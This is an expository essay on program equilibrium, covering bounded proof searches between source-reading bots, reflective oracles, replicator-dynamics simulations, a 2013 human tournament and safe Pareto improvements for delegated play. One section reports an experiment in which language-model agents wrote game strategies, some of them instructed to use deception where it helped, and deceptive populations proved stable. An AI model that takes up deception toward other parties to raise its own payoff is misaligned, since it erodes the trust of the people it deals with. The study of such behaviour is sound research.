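Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, found that programs can act rationally if they face only suitable games and rational opponents, and that the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. He also found that many other combinations of games and opponents allow rational play, but that each needs a different algorithm.

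Designers who rely on a particular kind of program, such as Critch's fair programs, also need to foresee choices to some extent in order to foresee outcomes.

### Proving that a search will fail

Duclaux and colleagues analyzed the games among twelve programs, giving every program that searches for proofs the same proof budget k. There are 78 pairings, including each program against a copy of itself. They determined the outcomes of 69 pairings for large k. The other nine depend on an open question in logic about the length of certain proofs.

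One of the nine is DUPOC against CupodTrollBot, a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is exactly that of CUPOD(k). CupodTrollBot defects if it finds such a proof and cooperates otherwise.

A person can easily see what CupodTrollBot does against DUPOC. DUPOC's code is not CUPOD's, so the claim that CupodTrollBot tries to prove is false. A sound proof system cannot prove a false claim, so the search fails whatever its budget, and CupodTrollBot cooperates.

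DUPOC needs to prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search finds no proof. DUPOC's proof must therefore show, in at most k symbols, that no string of at most k symbols proves the false claim. A proof that checked the strings one by one would be far too long.

The person took a shortcut by relying on the soundness of the proof system. DUPOC can't do this because its proof has to be written inside the system, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. For any particular number n, it can prove the weaker statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Only finitely many strings are that short, so a long enough proof can check them all. The open question is how short such a proof can be.

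This question matters for DUPOC because proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails amounts to proving that the system has no contradiction of about k symbols. The system can quickly prove that DUPOC's code differs from CUPOD's, so a proof that the two were identical would lead to a contradiction in a few more lines. Conversely, anything follows from a contradiction, so a short contradiction would yield a short proof that the two were identical. DUPOC needs the proof that the search fails to fit into roughly k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem and know of no result that shows whether such a proof fits.

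| | DUPOC | CupodTrollBot | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A proof fits within the budget** | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 |
| **No proof fits within the budget** | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 |

For each budget, one of these rows is correct. In work from 1979 and 1986, Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof must have at least n^ε symbols, where ε is some fixed number above zero. This lower bound doesn't decide between the rows. If ε were 1/2 and n were a million, for instance, the proof might need only the minimum of 1,000 symbols, or it might need 10 million.

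Duclaux and colleagues show that when a search with budget k fails, the proof system can't always prove within k symbols that it fails. They describe a program that searches, within budget k, for a proof that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proven statement would be false, which soundness rules out. The program therefore finds no proof and defects, but the system can't prove within k symbols that it defects.

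That program resembles CONTRARY, with a limited proof search in place of the predictor. CupodTrollBot's search is not about its own behaviour, so a proof that the search fails might be shorter, but nobody has found one short enough to fit within the limit.

A larger budget for DUPOC would solve the problem in this pairing. If CupodTrollBot's budget stays fixed, DUPOC's can be made large enough to allow a proof that checks every string CupodTrollBot searched. A larger budget doesn't help when two programs each need to prove that the other's search fails, because they can't both have the larger one.

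### The other undecided pairs

All nine undecided pairings involve DUPOC or a similar program called CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation". CIMCIC cooperates only if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", so it is also unexploitable. In each pairing, if the doubtful proofs don't fit within the budget, DUPOC or CIMCIC defects against an opponent that cooperates.

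Some of these opponents are quite simple. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. DUPOC defects against DefectBot only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. To cooperate with DBot, DUPOC would have to prove within its budget that its own search, with the same budget, fails against DefectBot.

CUPOD against CIMCIC has three possible outcomes. In 2022, Critch and colleagues ruled out only the outcome in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates, and listed the pairing as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues found that the outcome depends on which proof searches succeed. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate. If it doesn't, but CUPOD finds a proof that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

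The answer to the open question can also determine whether a pair is an equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues described a program called PrudentBot, which Duclaux and colleagues adapted to a limited budget. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It therefore defects against CooperateBot and earns 3, whereas DUPOC earns 2.

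When two copies of PrudentBot meet, each has to prove that the other defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects there only because its proof search fails, so the bounded consistency problem recurs. The two copies cooperate if the proof fits within the budget and defect if it doesn't. In Barasz and colleagues' version, with no limit on proof length, PrudentBot can prove that the search fails by using a slightly stronger proof system. That isn't enough in the limited version, because the proof also has to fit within the budget.

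Designers could read every line of PrudentBot and still not know whether two copies of it are a program equilibrium, because that depends on whether the copies cooperate. If they cooperate, they are an equilibrium, since PrudentBot is unexploitable and no program can earn more than 2 against it. If they defect, they are not, because either designer could get 2 instead of 1 by switching to a program that cooperates with the exact text of PrudentBot and defects against everything else. With a large budget, PrudentBot can easily prove what that program does, so it would cooperate.

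### What the check in Lean covers

The formalization by Duclaux and colleagues is about 159,000 lines long and contains some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it over about two months, using definitions and theorem statements that the researchers designed. The results don't depend on trusting those agents, because Lean's kernel, the small part of Lean that verifies proofs, checks every step.

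Readers do have to trust both the kernel and the library of mathematical logic that the work builds on. They also have to trust ten definitions of such things as the proof system, the length of a proof and what it means for a program to play an action. Lean can't check whether these definitions match what the researchers intended, but ten definitions are far easier to inspect than 159,000 lines.

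About 96,000 of the lines prove a single fact, a limit on how much work the system needs to check its own proofs. The result about two copies of DUPOC depends on this limit.

Many of the other theorems, like the one about two copies of DUPOC, hold only when k is above an unspecified threshold. For the nine undecided pairings, Lean has verified what happens if the relevant proofs fit within the budget and what happens if they don't, but not whether they fit.

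### Prediction with random answers

Fallenstein and colleagues showed that programs can predict each other consistently if they consult an oracle that answers some questions at random. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer in general. An oracle that solved the halting problem wouldn't be enough, because it would let a program predict ordinary programs but not other programs that consult the same oracle.

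They propose a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Given a program M and a probability p, the oracle answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the true probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever probabilities make all its answers consistent.

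Suppose CONTRARY asks this oracle whether CONTRARY will cooperate with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and CONTRARY would always defect. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and CONTRARY would always cooperate. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers as if by tossing a fair coin. The oracle has given CONTRARY's correct probability of cooperating, but neither the oracle nor anyone else can predict what CONTRARY will do on a particular occasion.

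To choose between two actions, a player can ask the oracle which has the higher expected payoff. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The player describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

and asks whether this probability is above 1/2, which it is exactly when action 1 is better.

In Matching Pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let h be the probability that the second player shows heads. Heads is then worth h to the first player and tails is worth 1 − h, so the formula gives h. If h were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and h would be 0. If h were below 1/2, the first would always show tails, so the second would always show heads and h would be 1. Therefore h must be 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to the first player's coin. These are the probabilities in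 the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such players always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it. In the stag hunt, both hunters hunt stag under one oracle and hare under another. Ann and Bob can predict each other because they consult the same oracle, which in effect determines the equilibrium they play. If they consulted different oracles, Ann might hunt stag while Bob hunted hare.

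The result concerns equilibria of the base game. Each player treats the other's action as unaffected by her own, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the oracle's output leads both players to defect, and they get 1 each. Reflective oracles make mutual prediction consistent, but players who use them this way don't get the cooperation that DUPOC makes possible.

An ordinary computer can work out the oracle's answers to a finite set of questions if the programs they concern consult the oracle only a limited number of times and only about questions in that set. The answers then correspond to a Nash equilibrium of a finite game. The question that CONTRARY asks about itself leads to a game with three players.

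*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that no reflective oracle is computable, so no ordinary program can give all of an oracle's answers. It also proves that one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that get ever closer to the right answer, though in general nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The halting problem is also limit-computable. One can guess that a program M never halts, run it, and change the guess if it halts. The guess is eventually right, but while M is still running, nobody can tell in general whether the guess will have to change.

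The same work proves that reflective oracles don't solve the halting problem, because their random answers hide too much information. So even with the limit-computable oracle, a designer has no general procedure for finding the best response to p, since she could use one to determine whether M halts.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to games with many moves, in which players learn about each other as they play. For this kind of learning, each player should start by giving some positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on her beliefs about the other's, which depend in turn on his beliefs about hers. The paper constructs a set of limit-computable strategies that meets the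 condition for every computable game. Even if the players don't know the game's rules at the start, some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. But a player running one of these strategies on a real computer would have to stop the calculation before each move without knowing whether the current answer was close to the final one.

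## Equilibrium reached by selection instead of foresight

Critch and colleagues hold that modeling designers as being in equilibrium makes sense only if the designers can foresee what their programs will do. The most serious objection is that an equilibrium can describe where a population settles even when nobody in it predicts anything. Designers may copy the programs that earn a lot and abandon the ones that earn little. If every program was in use at the start and the mix of programs eventually settles, no program would earn more than those that remain, so the result is an equilibrium.

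### Equilibrium in a population

John Nash gave this account himself in his 1950 thesis. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes the passage where he proposes a "mass-action" interpretation of equilibrium. He imagines a large population for each position in the game, with players matched at random. The participants don't need "full knowledge of the total structure of the game" or to reason about it. They only gather evidence about how well each strategy has done. An equilibrium is then a stable set of frequencies with which the populations use their strategies.

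In the stag hunt described earlier, suppose a large crowd of hunters pairs up at random each day. If 80 percent of them hunt stag, stag is worth 3.2 on average and hare is worth 3, so hare hunters who notice this will switch until everyone hunts stag. If only 70 percent hunt stag, stag is worth 2.8, and the crowd moves towards hare. Either way, the crowd reaches an equilibrium without anyone forecasting what a partner will do. The mixed equilibrium, in which exactly 75 percent hunt stag, doesn't last, because any small deviation from 75 percent grows.

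Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* distinguishes two routes to equilibrium, eductive and evolutive. In an eductive process, players work out the equilibrium by reasoning about one another. In an evolutive process, they reach it by trial and error, which can be as fast as a market adjusting or as slow as biological evolution. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions belong to the eductive route. Designers who can't reason their way to an equilibrium may therefore still reach one by trial and error.

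Players who learn from experience may also settle on a self-confirming equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Each player does what is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs are right about everything she observes but may be wrong about what would happen if she did something else. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described and named the concept in 1993, and Duclaux and colleagues also credit Pierpaolo Battigalli's 1987 undergraduate thesis.

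Suppose a designer keeps submitting DefectBot and always meets DUPOC. Both programs defect, and each designer gets 1. She believes the opposing program would defect against anything she submitted, and every game she plays is consistent with this. But if she submitted DUPOC with a large proof budget, both programs would cooperate and she would get 2. The other designer can't get more than 1 against DefectBot, so he has no reason to change. The pair is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a program equilibrium.

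Self-confirming equilibrium requires very little foresight, since designers need to be right only about the games their programs actually play. As a result, an analyst who assumes a program equilibrium may predict the wrong outcome. A single trial of DUPOC would have corrected this designer's belief, so whether such mistaken beliefs last depends heavily on how much designers experiment.

### How successful programs spread

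The usual model of selection is the replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary biology. Programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows if it earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less. Let x be a program's share, π its average payoff against the current population, and m the average payoff of the whole population. Then

rate of change of x = x(π − m)

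The model doesn't depend on any particular psychology. According to *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, several kinds of simple behaviour follow this equation on average, including copying people who do better and repeating actions that worked well before.

Duclaux and colleagues applied the replicator dynamics to eight programs that read each other's full source code. Their payoffs differ slightly from the ones used so far: mutual cooperation gives each designer 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and if only one program defects, its designer gets 3 and the other designer loses 1. The table shows one step of 0.1 units of time, starting from a population in which each program has a 12.5 percent share.

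| Program | How it decides | Average payoff | Share after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | Cooperates if it proves that its opponent will | 1.875 | 13.6% |
| **TitForTatBot** | Does what its opponent does to CooperateBot | 1.625 | 13.2% |
| **OBot** | Cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 1.375 | 12.9% |
| **CooperateBot** | Always cooperates | 0.875 | 12.3% |
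| **CUPOD** | Defects if it proves that its opponent will | 0.875 | 12.3% |
| **EBot** | Defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise runs further tests | 0.875 | 12.3% |
| **DefectBot** | Always defects | 0.75 | 12.1% |
| **DBot** | Does the opposite of what its opponent does to DefectBot | 0 | 11.2% |

DUPOC, for example, gets 2 against CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and a copy of itself, 3 against DBot, EBot and CUPOD, and 0 against DefectBot and OBot, for an average of 1.875 over the eight pairings. The population's average is about 1.031, so DUPOC's share grows by 0.125 × (1.875 − 1.031) × 0.1, or about one percentage point. The new shares change every program's average payoff in the next step. OBot does well at first by exploiting TitForTatBot, DBot and EBot, but it gets nothing from DUPOC, and it disappears by the end of every run.

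The equilibria of this eight-program game fall into three groups. In the first, both programs always cooperate and each designer gets 2. The second contains only one mixture, of CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6), in which both programs cooperate in 11 games out of 18 and the average payoff is 3/2. In the third, both programs always defect and each designer gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random and followed each until it settled. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every run, with a final share between 15 and 100 percent. In 955 runs, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it.

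These populations didn't settle on mutual defection, even though it is an equilibrium, because DUPOC can invade it. Among DefectBots, DUPOC earns 0 like everyone else, but it earns 2 whenever it meets its own copy, so it spreads. It can also invade the mixture with partial cooperation, where it earns 3/2 against the existing programs, which equals the average payoff, and 2 against itself.

DUPOC, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all cooperate with one another, so selection doesn't favour any of them once the other programs are gone. But some mixes of the three would let other programs return. Let c be CooperateBot's share and t be TitForTatBot's. DefectBot would earn 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the others, so it stays out only if 3c ≤ 2. OBot would earn 2 from CooperateBot and 3 from TitForTatBot, so it stays out only if 2c + 3t ≤ 2. Under both conditions, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot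 can make up at most 8/9 of the population, so DUPOC must make up at least 1/9, the minimum mentioned earlier.

The replicator dynamics leave out chance. In a real population, CooperateBot's share could drift above two-thirds by chance, since nothing pushes it back down. Defectors would then spread again, so the population would have settled on cooperation only temporarily.

The results also depend on which programs are available. Removing CUPOD made no difference, but adding two programs reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5 percent. One of them, DupocTrollBot, gives DefectBot an advantage by cooperating with it, as it does with every program except DUPOC. When Duclaux and colleagues added two more programs that act on proofs, every population again reached full cooperation.

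Among the original eight programs, the outcomes of DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot depend on the unsolved question about proof lengths. The main analysis assumes that the necessary proofs don't fit within the budget, so DUPOC defects. If they fit, both programs cooperate in these pairings, and two more partially cooperative equilibria appear. In that case, 95.9 percent of the populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

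Those 41 populations would probably have left defection eventually, but only in a model that allows very small shares. If DUPOC has a tiny share d among defectors, it earns about 2d, so its share grows at a rate of about 2d². It therefore needs about 1/(2d) units of time to become common. With a share of one in ten billion, that is five billion units, but the longest simulations ran for only one billion. In a population of a million programs, DUPOC would have died out long before then.

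### Selection when programs learn less about each other

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the experiment with transparency maps, which tell each program only how likely it is to be facing each of the eight programs. A program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, which the researchers call the program's caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if that total is at least 80 percent.

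Transparency is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Two kinds of signal also blur the programs' identities. Behavioural signals tend to make a program confuse opponents that act alike, while syntactic signals tend to make it confuse opponents with similar code.

At a caution of 0.8 with behavioural signals, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium rises with caution:

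| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except that with behavioural signals they never settled in three narrow ranges of transparency.

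The jump at 0.48 is abrupt partly because the programs act on a threshold. As transparency increases, a program's probabilities change smoothly, but its action flips as soon as their total reaches 0.8. Programs that responded gradually might produce a gentler change. The last row also follows from this rule. Unless transparency is complete, the signals always leave some probability that the opponent is DefectBot, so a version of DUPOC that requires certainty never cooperates.

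These thresholds hold only if the undecided proofs don't fit within the budget. If they do fit, full cooperation still wins at high transparency, but at higher levels of caution it is also an equilibrium in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps between them.

### When people wrote the programs

Duclaux and colleagues worked out their programs' actions by proof. Alex Mennen instead ran programs against each other in a 2013 tournament on the website LessWrong. Entrants wrote them in the programming language Scheme, and each program could read and run its opponent's source code before choosing to cooperate or defect. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, includes an example program that follows the same rule as TitForTatBot, cooperating only if its opponent would cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

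Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winner, Margaret Sy's program, defected about 80 percent of the time.

With only one game per pairing, luck mattered a great deal. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, although they behaved identically. A reader later ran the whole tournament another 100 times and posted the average scores:

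| Entry | Official score | Average of 100 reruns | How it played |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated only with the three programs that always cooperate |
| **selbram** | 34 | 36.15 | Meant to imitate its opponent, but defected in every official game |
| **Margaret Sy** | 39 | 34.95 | Random, mostly defecting |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | 36 | 32.48 | Random, with even chances |
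| **rpglover64** | 38 | 32.03 | Random, with even chances |

The random programs ranked lower in the reruns, but the programs above them hardly cooperated either. The tournament's results were therefore very different from those of the simulated populations, in which cooperation always won.

Some entrants lacked foresight of both kinds. One noticed before the deadline that his program defected against its own copy and cooperated with a program that always defects, but he submitted it anyway. Afterwards, selbram wrote that he had expected many more imitators and much more mutual cooperation. Another reader thought that the most ambitious entrants had prepared for opponents as elaborate as their own programs, and so neglected the many simple ones.

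The tournament had only one generation, so none of this is evidence against selection. Several readers predicted that the random programs would do badly in a second tournament, since others could easily detect them and defect. The format was also a poor test of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an entrant who wants to win the tournament cares about rank as well as points. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before it defected, so that opponents that ran it more than once would exceed their time limit and lose a point. The delay didn't earn Quinn anything, but it lowered a rival's score.

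### When language models wrote the programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs over many rounds. They first tested whether models could predict what a program would do. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6 percent of the programs, and for 84.2 percent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

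This is some evidence that language models can foresee outcomes by reading code, but the task was easier than the cases that worried Critch and colleagues. The opponent never varied, and the programs responded to past moves, not to source code. Even so, the models made more mistakes with programs that act partly at random.

In the main experiment, two agents based on the language model Kimi K2 played each other. Each agent wrote a strategy in words, turned it into a Python program, and saw how the program did over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They repeated this ten times, and before each new attempt an agent could read its opponent's previous program. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played. In each round, both programs scored 3 if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0.

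The researchers gave each agent one of three instructions: maximise its score, maximise it as cooperatively as possible, or maximise it using deception where that helped. They ran each pairing ten times and repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can collect coins at each other's expense.

The agents adapted to each other. A second language model judged only 9.9 percent of the later programs to be unrelated to what the opponent had just submitted. But the programs themselves read their opponents' code much less after the first attempt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. This kind of cooperation comes from playing several rounds and doesn't need transparent programs.

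Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then averaged the payoffs for each pairing of instructions and applied the replicator dynamics. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over from every mixed starting point.

The researchers call such stable points approximate program equilibria, without formally defining the term. The condition is much weaker than program equilibrium, which requires that no program would do better. Stability here shows only that none of the three instructions would do better against the population, and the researchers didn't search for a better program.

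For example, two copies of tit for tat earn 30 points each over ten rounds. A program that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 against tit for tat, so two copies are not a program equilibrium. The gain is only 2 points in 30, so it may be fair to call the pair an "approximate" equilibrium. But nobody has measured how much designers could gain by deviating from the experiment's stable points.

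In a smaller experiment, pairs of agents based on another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. The agents couldn't coordinate, yet their programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves over ten matches of 20 rounds. Two CliqueBots whose text differed at all would have defected throughout. The result probably overstates how well independent designers would do, because both agents used the same model and the same instructions, and those instructions suggested starting with cooperation.

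### What selection needs

Critch and colleagues could reply that selection requires repetition, whereas their argument concerns single encounters. Two companies whose bylaws settle one large dispute between them can't learn from the result in time to change it. The reply limits the objection but doesn't defeat it, because mass action requires only that many similar encounters take place and that later designers can see how earlier programs did. The same two designers don't have to meet again. Bidding programs on an auction site may meet these conditions, but programs that decide something unprecedented do not.

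For selection to reach an equilibrium, the available programs also have to stay much the same for long enough. Selection can only spread programs that somebody has already submitted, and each new program changes what the others earn, as DupocTrollBot did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents replaced their programs after every match, so no single program had time to spread.

Another reply is that the theorists still had to work out the outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues took the payoffs from theorems and let a simulated population respond to them, so the result depends on getting those payoffs right. In the game with CUPOD, DUPOC and DefectBot, the replicator dynamics lead to universal defection if the analyst uses the payoff table based on the regress argument, but with the correct table, DUPOC takes over and everyone cooperates.

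So analysts need the outcomes first here too, but designers may not need to foresee them, because they could run their programs and see what they earn. That works well for programs that simulate each other, but not for DUPOC, whose proof search would not finish. Selection can't favour DUPOC for cooperating with its own copy if nobody can run the two copies long enough to see them cooperate. Designers would need the well-organised proof search that Critch and colleagues conjectured, and building one requires some of the theory that selection was supposed to replace.

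### When learning does not settle

A population can also keep changing forever. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives the example of side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three types. Orange males dominate blue ones, blue males outcompete yellow ones by cooperating, and yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate. Each type becomes common in turn and then gives way to the type that beats it, so no equilibrium describes the population at a given moment.

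Duclaux and colleagues' populations also never settled in three ranges of low transparency, one of which, at a caution of 0.9, ran from 0.34 to 0.37. The populations cycled among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both programs cooperated in only about a fifth of games. The game had equilibria throughout, but a designer who assumed the population was at one of them would have been wrong. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which learning agents that could see into each other failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

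Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that this difficulty is general. They studied "uncoupled" rules, under which players continuously adjust their strategies in response to their own payoffs and the others' behaviour, without using the others' payoffs. They showed that no smooth, deterministic rule of this kind leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. But in 2006 they showed that if a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, players who keep trying actions at random until nobody wants to change will eventually find one. Designers could do this with eight programs, but it offers little help when they can choose among all programs of a few thousand characters.

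Even experience may not teach designers to predict each other. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that in some repeated games where rational players don't know each other's payoffs, the players can't all learn to predict one another, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, her opponent sees the action and may change his plans, which makes her prediction wrong.

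Reading source code removes part of this problem, because a program can read its opponent's current code instead of inferring it from past games. The designers may still face the problem when they choose what to submit next. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents, for example, could study the program their opponent had just used, but by the time they had written a reply, the opponent was writing a different program.

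## Choosing instructions without forecasting what the agents will do

Designers who face an unprecedented encounter may be unable to work out what their agents will do, but they may still be able to show that one way of instructing the agents is better than another. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for instructions that leave every designer at least as well off as she would otherwise have been, whatever the agents would have done.

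Each designer in the model has a representative, such as a person under contract or a piece of software. She trusts it to play better than she could, so by default she tells it to play the game as well as it can. She doesn't know what it will do, and she can't or won't assign probabilities to its possible actions.

### The Demand Game

In the paper's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert that lies between them. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise a military or rely on the country's leader alone. Aliceland picks the row:

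| | DM | RM | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand with military (DM)** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain with military (RM)** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand with leader (DL)** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain with leader (RL)** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both military actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones. That leaves the commissions with DM and RM. In each of the two equilibria without randomising, one country demands the desert and the other refrains. If each commission expects the other to choose RM, both choose DM and the countries go to war.

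The parliaments could rule out war by agreeing on an outcome in advance, but they may not find one that both accept. If each expects its own commission to win the desert, each expects a payoff of 2, and no agreement gives both countries 2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that to get a better deal, each side may claim to expect its favourite outcome, whatever it really believes.

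Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the parliaments forbid their commissions to raise a military and reward them according to this table:

| | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs the commissions would have faced with DM and RM, so they should play the two games in the same way. But if both leaders demand the desert, no war follows, and each *country* gets 1 even though each commission is paid as if it had got −3. The four possibilities match up as follows:

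| By default | Countries' payoffs | With the new instructions | Countries' payoffs | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DM, DM** | −3, −3 | DL, DL | 1, 1 | 4 |
| **DM, RM** | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 | 0 |
| **RM, DM** | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 | 0 |
| **RM, RM** | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 | 0 |

The artificial −3 is essential. If the parliaments banned the military but rewarded the commissions according to the countries' true payoffs, demanding would dominate refraining, and both commissions would demand. Each country would then get 1, which is better than war, but Aliceland would be a point worse off if its commission would otherwise have won the desert.

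According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post the following year.

### The definition and the assumptions behind it

Let Γ be the original game and let Γˢ be a game in which the representatives choose from some or all of the same actions, possibly with different payoffs to aim for. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that results if they play Γ, which the designers don't know, and let u be the designers' own payoffs. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, with certainty and for every designer,

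u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

The improvement is strict if at least one designer also has some chance of getting more. In the Demand Game it is strict if there is any chance that the commissions would have gone to war.

Nobody can establish this inequality without assuming something about Π. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions:

1. Representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and removing such an action from a game doesn't change how they play it.
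2. If two games contain no strictly dominated actions and are equivalent, representatives play them equivalently. Games are equivalent if one can turn the first into the second by renaming actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

The first assumption reduces the Demand Game to DM and RM, and the second matches that smaller game with the one the commissions now play.

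Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions are consistent by imagining that each representative owns a book. Every game without dominated actions has a page in the book, and equivalent games share a page. The representative removes the dominated actions from the game it faces, finds the page for the game that remains and plays the action recommended there. Such representatives satisfy both assumptions, but a designer who hasn't read the books can't predict what they will play.

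With only these two assumptions, deciding whether a game has one of these improvements is NP-complete, even with two players. A computer can check a proposed improvement quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every large game. The obvious method is to remove the dominated actions and try every way of replacing the remaining ones with actions from the full game. In the Demand Game, two of each player's four actions remain, so there are 12 × 12 = 144 ways to try. If ten of each player's twenty actions remained, there would be about 4.5 × 10²³.

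The search becomes easy if the representatives can use meaningless moves, called tokens, which the designers then translate into outcomes of the original game or lotteries over them. The designers can replace any outcome that leaves room for improvement and keep the rest.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, extended the approach to anyone who must choose which game others will play, such as an auction designer. They call the question of which equilibrium players will reach "unsolved and probably unsolvable". If the chooser may make arbitrary assumptions about how the outcomes of different games are related, determining which games are safe improvements on others is again computationally hard. Under natural assumptions like the two above, a computer can efficiently find every safe improvement among a given set of games by applying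 a few simple rules of inference.

### The forecasts that remain

The two assumptions are limited forecasts. The second, for example, implies that Aliceland's commission will demand the desert in one game if it would have done so in the other, but leaves open whether it will make that demand.

That could be false if the story behind the numbers matters. A commission that would never risk a real war might be more willing to demand the desert when it risks only its own pay. Suppose Bobbesia's commission would have refrained by default while Aliceland's demanded, but under the new instructions both demand. Aliceland then gets 1 instead of 2. If Aliceland's commission instead refrained while Bobbesia's demanded, Aliceland would get 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer worries about context by saying that it should count as part of the game, so the assumption would not apply to two games whose contexts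 differ in ways that matter. This protects the assumption, but the parliaments still have to judge whether the difference between risking war and risking pay matters.

All four outcomes of the modified game give the countries 2 points in total and neither country less than 0, so the new instructions prevent war whatever the commissions do. The parliaments need the second assumption only to be sure that neither of them does worse than it would have by default.

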